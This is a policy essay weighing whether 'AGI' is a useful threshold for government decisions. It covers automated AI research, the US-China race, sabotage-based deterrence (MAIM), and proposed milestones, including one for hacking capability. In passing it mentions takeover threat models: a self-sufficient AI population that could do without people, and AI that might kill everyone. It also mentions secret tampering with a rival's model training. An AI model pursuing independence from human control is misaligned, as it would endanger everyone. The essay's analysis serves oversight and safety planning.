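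The argument that decisions need a sharp line holds up best for a project to build AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a government running a "Manhattan Project for AGI" could not tell when it had succeeded or how much more it needed to spend.

### AI that does AI research

The main objection to their argument is that there could be a real break if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Progress might then speed up so much that the date mattered a great deal. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". In its example, a developer builds one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and then makes 10,000 copies, which would nominally do the work of a million researchers. Even if this made progress only ten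 times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit. Some data has to come from people or the physical world, computing power costs money, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and miss better ones. But they admit they could be wrong and say early warning of AI that improves itself is important. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability. A model could meet a definition of AGI and be far from improving itself, or the other way round.

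This large concession means that, even on their view, at least one development in AI would be a reason to act, and that officials should watch for it directly instead of asking about AGI.

AI could also speed up AI research without starting a self-sustaining process. Suppose better tools raise the pace of research by 10%, and the better models that result raise it again. If each gain is half the previous one, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and they never add up to more than 20%. If each gain is at least as big as the one before, the pace keeps rising until something else, such as chips, runs short.

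METR found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but the size of that speed-up doesn't establish whether each gain is bigger than the last. A useful warning system would have to compare several generations of models, which is hard while companies redact their evidence, as Anthropic did.

### Whether a few months' lead could be decisive

Chinese companies seem to be months behind American ones. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this lead could be enough, because the first country to automate AI research might reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, before its rivals could respond. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage".

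Suppose the leader is four months ahead and automated research makes its progress ten times as fast. In the four months before the rival automates its own research, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too and stays four months behind, but that lag now represents 40 months of progress at the old pace. The lead would be decisive only if improvements on that scale gave the leader an overwhelming advantage and it used that advantage within four months.

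Now suppose a shortage of chips or power stations stops progress after 24 months' worth of improvements at the old pace. At ten times that pace, the leader reaches the limit in 2.4 months. The rival starts four months late, so it reaches the limit after 6.4 months and draws level. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson think something like this is more likely. They point out that technologies usually bring diminishing returns and that AI models improve slowly relative to the computing power that goes into them.

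They also argue that knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built its reasoning model o1, but rivals learned from its release that the approach worked, which helps explain why DeepSeek needed only four months to follow. Some companies also train their models on the answers of a competitor's model. Anthropic says three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but they think those leads depend on factories and hands-on skill, which are harder to copy.

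These examples show how quickly rivals copy a product they can see and use. A company that automated its own research would not have to release anything, and its rivals might not learn for some time that it had worked. Spies and departing employees could still reveal the secret, but a four-month lag after release may be a poor guide to how long it would last.

Even a large lead in AI might give a country less power over its rivals than people expect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a country with nuclear weapons. To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to find nearly all its submarines and mobile launchers at once, and could never rehearse the attack. The target could also use decoys or smuggle in bombs.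 Hendrycks and Khoja think a superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence anyway. Nobody can test this, but however clever the planner is, a leader would still have to stake millions of lives on a plan that had never been tried.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that even supporters of American limits on chip sales expect them to widen the gap with China by no more than a few months. Those months may matter a great deal if automated research takes off as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, but very little if countries benefit from AI mainly by adopting it over decades. An official can't choose between these views by finding out when China will reach AGI.

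### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some decisions seem to need a sharp line because the action is drastic. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes one, the sabotage of a rival's AI project, and reasons as follows:

1. A state that races for dominance through AI endangers its rivals. If it loses control of the AI, everybody is at risk, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy.
2. Rivals therefore won't wait to see what happens. They will try to disable the project first.
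3. They can probably do so, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury and companies' security is weak.
4. Each state knows this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still strike back. They describe a ladder of escalation from spying, through secret tampering with a model's training, open cyberattacks on data centres and missile strikes, to wider hostilities. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, shortly before the first Chinese test.

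But a state needs to know what would provoke an attack. The paper says a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that state's project poses "an unacceptable risk". Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line.

Some arithmetic shows why "unacceptable" is an unclear line. Suppose a government rates the harm from sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, at 1 and the harm from losing the race at 50, and thinks sabotage works half the time. It then gains on average from attacking if the chance that its rival would otherwise win is above 4%, because 4% × 0.5 × 50 = 1. A government that rates the harm from losing at 10 would wait until the chance reached 20%. The rival can't see the other government's estimate of that chance or the harms it has assumed, so it can't tell how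 close it is to being attacked.

*Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published it, is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt development of the most advanced AI. Three of the conditions concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the other side must be able to see when it crosses, and both must understand where the line is. The remaining four cover whether the threat is believable, whether it outweighs what the state hopes to gain, and whether the state's leaders take consequences into account at all.

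The obvious candidate for a line is fully automated AI research, and MIRI finds several problems with it:

- It may come too late. Some people expect the process to move too fast for a rival to notice and respond.
- A company can approach it in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing".
- A company that only wants a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher.
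- A model can gain abilities after its main training, when developers give it better tools, in ways that even they can't fully predict.

The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* is also circular, because it expects the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and by MIRI's account it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit.

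An observer can also overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example of each. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a better training method. The second mistake has a precedent in DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials although they had been following Chinese chip supplies for years. The CIA made a similar mistake by relying on uranium ore.

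Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated AI research is a usable line, since most projections put months or years between its start and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have said that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws use words like "reasonable" and still change how people behave. But they concede that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would not work, because the word means too little to shape what the rival expects.

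These examples support vague lines less than they seem to. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, even if they disagreed about whether it was bad enough for a nuclear response. The lack of attacks on the grid may also have causes other than the threat of such a response. "Reasonable" works in law because a judge eventually decides what it means in each case. If China and the United States disagreed about whether a project had automated its research, they might have neither a visible event nor a judge.

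MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to watch, much as inspectors could weigh the uranium behind Israel's red line for Iran. MIRI acknowledges that such a line would also stop a great deal of harmless and useful AI. A state that watches computing power still has to guess how close it is to danger, just as a state that waits for automated research has to guess whether its rival has achieved it.

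### Ambiguity, speed and belief

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks this guesswork is the main danger. In her essay for the collection, she argues that states are most likely to misjudge each other in the "pre-AGI zone", when they know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how far a rival has got. She therefore prefers fast development, as long as it is open enough for governments to follow test results and the scale of training. She thinks that AGI, once it exists, might even calm crises by helping leaders predict how the other side will react.

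Her argument depends on AGI arriving clearly enough to end the ambiguity. If systems meet some definitions years before they meet others, the dangerous period has no obvious end, and moving faster won't necessarily get anyone out of it. She says the United States and the Soviet Union operated under deep uncertainty from 1945 to 1962, which led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, yet thirteen of those years came after the Soviet test. The test showed who had the bomb, but not how many bombs the other side had or what it would risk. If openness is what reduces the danger, governments could also be open while moving more slowly.

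Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries that race each other cut corners on safety and security. He writes that AI companies once held back some finished models for many months but now often give outside testers only days or weeks, though he allows that better testing methods explain part of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage expects the consequences to get worse as armies adopt AI, for example if automated weapons escalate a clash before people understand what is happening.

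Brundage says his argument doesn't depend on AGI, though he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. So some of their disagreement about speed may come from different ideas of what is coming and when. They agree more about what to do. Both want governments to track computing power and check what developers do with it, and neither measure requires anyone to decide when AGI has arrived.

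Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, writes in his essay that leaders' expectations about progress towards AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to win might attack first. The rival, expecting this, might attack even earlier.

A company's declaration of AGI could give a rival government a reason to act. A government that took OpenAI's "AGI era" seriously might start sabotaging data centres, even if the announcement showed nothing about the model. Mueller therefore advises the United States not to oversell what AGI could do. He also thinks China might prefer to follow closely behind and use what American companies discover, in which case it would have little reason to attack them.

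Mueller also sees drawbacks in sharp red lines. A precise threat is easier to believe, but a rival can safely go right up to the line, and leaders dislike promises that leave them no flexibility. So a government might want an exact line for its own planning but prefer not to publish it.

### No finish line

The White House promised in its 2025 AI plan that America will win the race just as it won the space race. Arbel and Tokson object that the space race had a finish line, the Moon landing, and that AI competition has none. Each country will keep gaining abilities and copying the other's. The only way to win would be to permanently stop the other country from competing, by conquering it, destroying its AI industry or threatening it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson say that policymakers who intend this should tell the public. They also worry that talk of a race can start one, as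 each side treats the other's spending as proof of hostile plans.

The nuclear arms race had no finish line either. The 1949 test showed that the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but the Soviet Union and the United States both went on building weapons for decades. A milestone can have an exact date without deciding who wins, so the lack of a finish line doesn't explain why AGI is hard to date. It is a reason to doubt that a country should accept almost any risk to reach AGI first. Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead is worth having, but they want officials to weigh its benefits against its costs, as they would for medicines or power stations.

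### More specific milestones

If officials and forecasters stop asking about AGI, they need something else to ask about. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy who once sat on OpenAI's board, compares AGI to a cloud. From far away it was a useful direction to point in, but today's best models are inside it, past some definitions and well short of others. She suggests that people who expect a sudden change should name what they think will cause it:

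- Fully automated AI research, which could make progress explode.
- AI that adapts as well as people do, which could cause mass unemployment that never reverses.
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

Automated research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI consciousness each come with a reason to care, which "AGI" lacks. But each still needs a test for whether it has happened. Research is automated gradually, "as adaptable as people" raises the same problems as "AGI", and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

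Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has worked out one of them in more detail. She proposes a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they need, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power grid, mine raw materials and build new chips. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

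Cotra's milestone depends on what people build as well as on how capable the models are. A model that could run a power station doesn't count if people still run all the power stations and there are no robots to replace them. She considers this an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains soon after AI can do the work, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

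Cotra's milestone, self-sufficient AI, is also connected to a danger she studies, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But nobody will test self-sufficiency by removing all the people, so observers would have to estimate what would happen without them, much as analysts estimate how quickly a nuclear threshold state could build a bomb. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining humans are essential. She also says that people shouldn't wait for a clear case before taking precautions. So her milestone may be more useful as something to forecast than as a trigger for action.

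OpenAI's Critical level for hacking ability is closer to a trigger. It is above OpenAI's High level and roughly describes a model that can break into well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it said Astra had reached it, and that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

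OpenAI's first statement could be useful even though it didn't claim that Astra had crossed the line. A company that acts when it can't rule out danger may waste some effort, but if it waits for proof, the model may already be dangerous. The two statements don't show when Astra became this capable. Its abilities may have changed in those 25 days, or OpenAI may only have learned more about them.

OpenAI declared Astra Critical, and two days later it welcomed people to the "AGI era" with the same model. Outsiders could ask whether OpenAI had kept its word about the Critical level, but not about AGI, because it had attached restrictions only to the Critical level. A weakness of that level is that OpenAI sets it, tests its own model and announces the result, much as it once had the right to decide when it had reached AGI.

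### What a usable milestone has to state

A milestone that is supposed to guide a decision should answer seven questions in advance. Here is an imaginary example, for a government that worries about hacking:

| Question | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which ability? | Breaking into company networks without human help | A model can be strong at this and weak at almost everything else |
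| How do testers measure it? | On simulated networks that they keep secret | Companies can train on tests they have seen |
| What level counts? | Networks that take a skilled person 10 hours to break into | A higher level can move the date by many months |
| How often must the model succeed? | In one attempt out of ten | Users and attackers need different rates |
| Under what conditions? | With the best available tools, no safety filters and a fixed budget | The same model can score 63% or 99% with different software |
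| Who judges? | A government testing institute, named in advance | A company has an interest in the answer |
| What happens next? | Only approved users get the model, and operators of power and water systems get a warning | Without this, crossing the line changes nothing |

A 10% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try again, since ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. A bank that wanted a model to move customers' money would need a rate far above 90%. The required rate should therefore depend on the decision, and two offices can reasonably use different rates for the same model.

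The level should also follow from how long the government needs to act. Suppose the real danger begins with networks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and that the length of task models can manage doubles every T months. If the government tests models every m months and then needs L months to respond, it should draw the line at

40 hours × 2^(−(L + m)/T)

With tests every two months, six months to respond and a doubling time of four months, the exponent is −2 and the line belongs at 10 hours, as in the table. If models improved twice as fast, the line would have to drop to 2.5 hours and would catch many more harmless models. Faster progress therefore shrinks disputes about the date but leaves less time between the warning and the danger. At the original pace, a government that responded in two months instead of six could raise the line to 20 hours and have fewer false alarms.

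This works best for models the institute can test. For a model that a Chinese company keeps to itself, an American agency would have to rely on spies, chip counts and published results, and its judgment would again be an estimate. The agency could still write down beforehand what evidence would count and how it would respond. If its judgment turned out to be wrong, it would at least know which assumptions to change.
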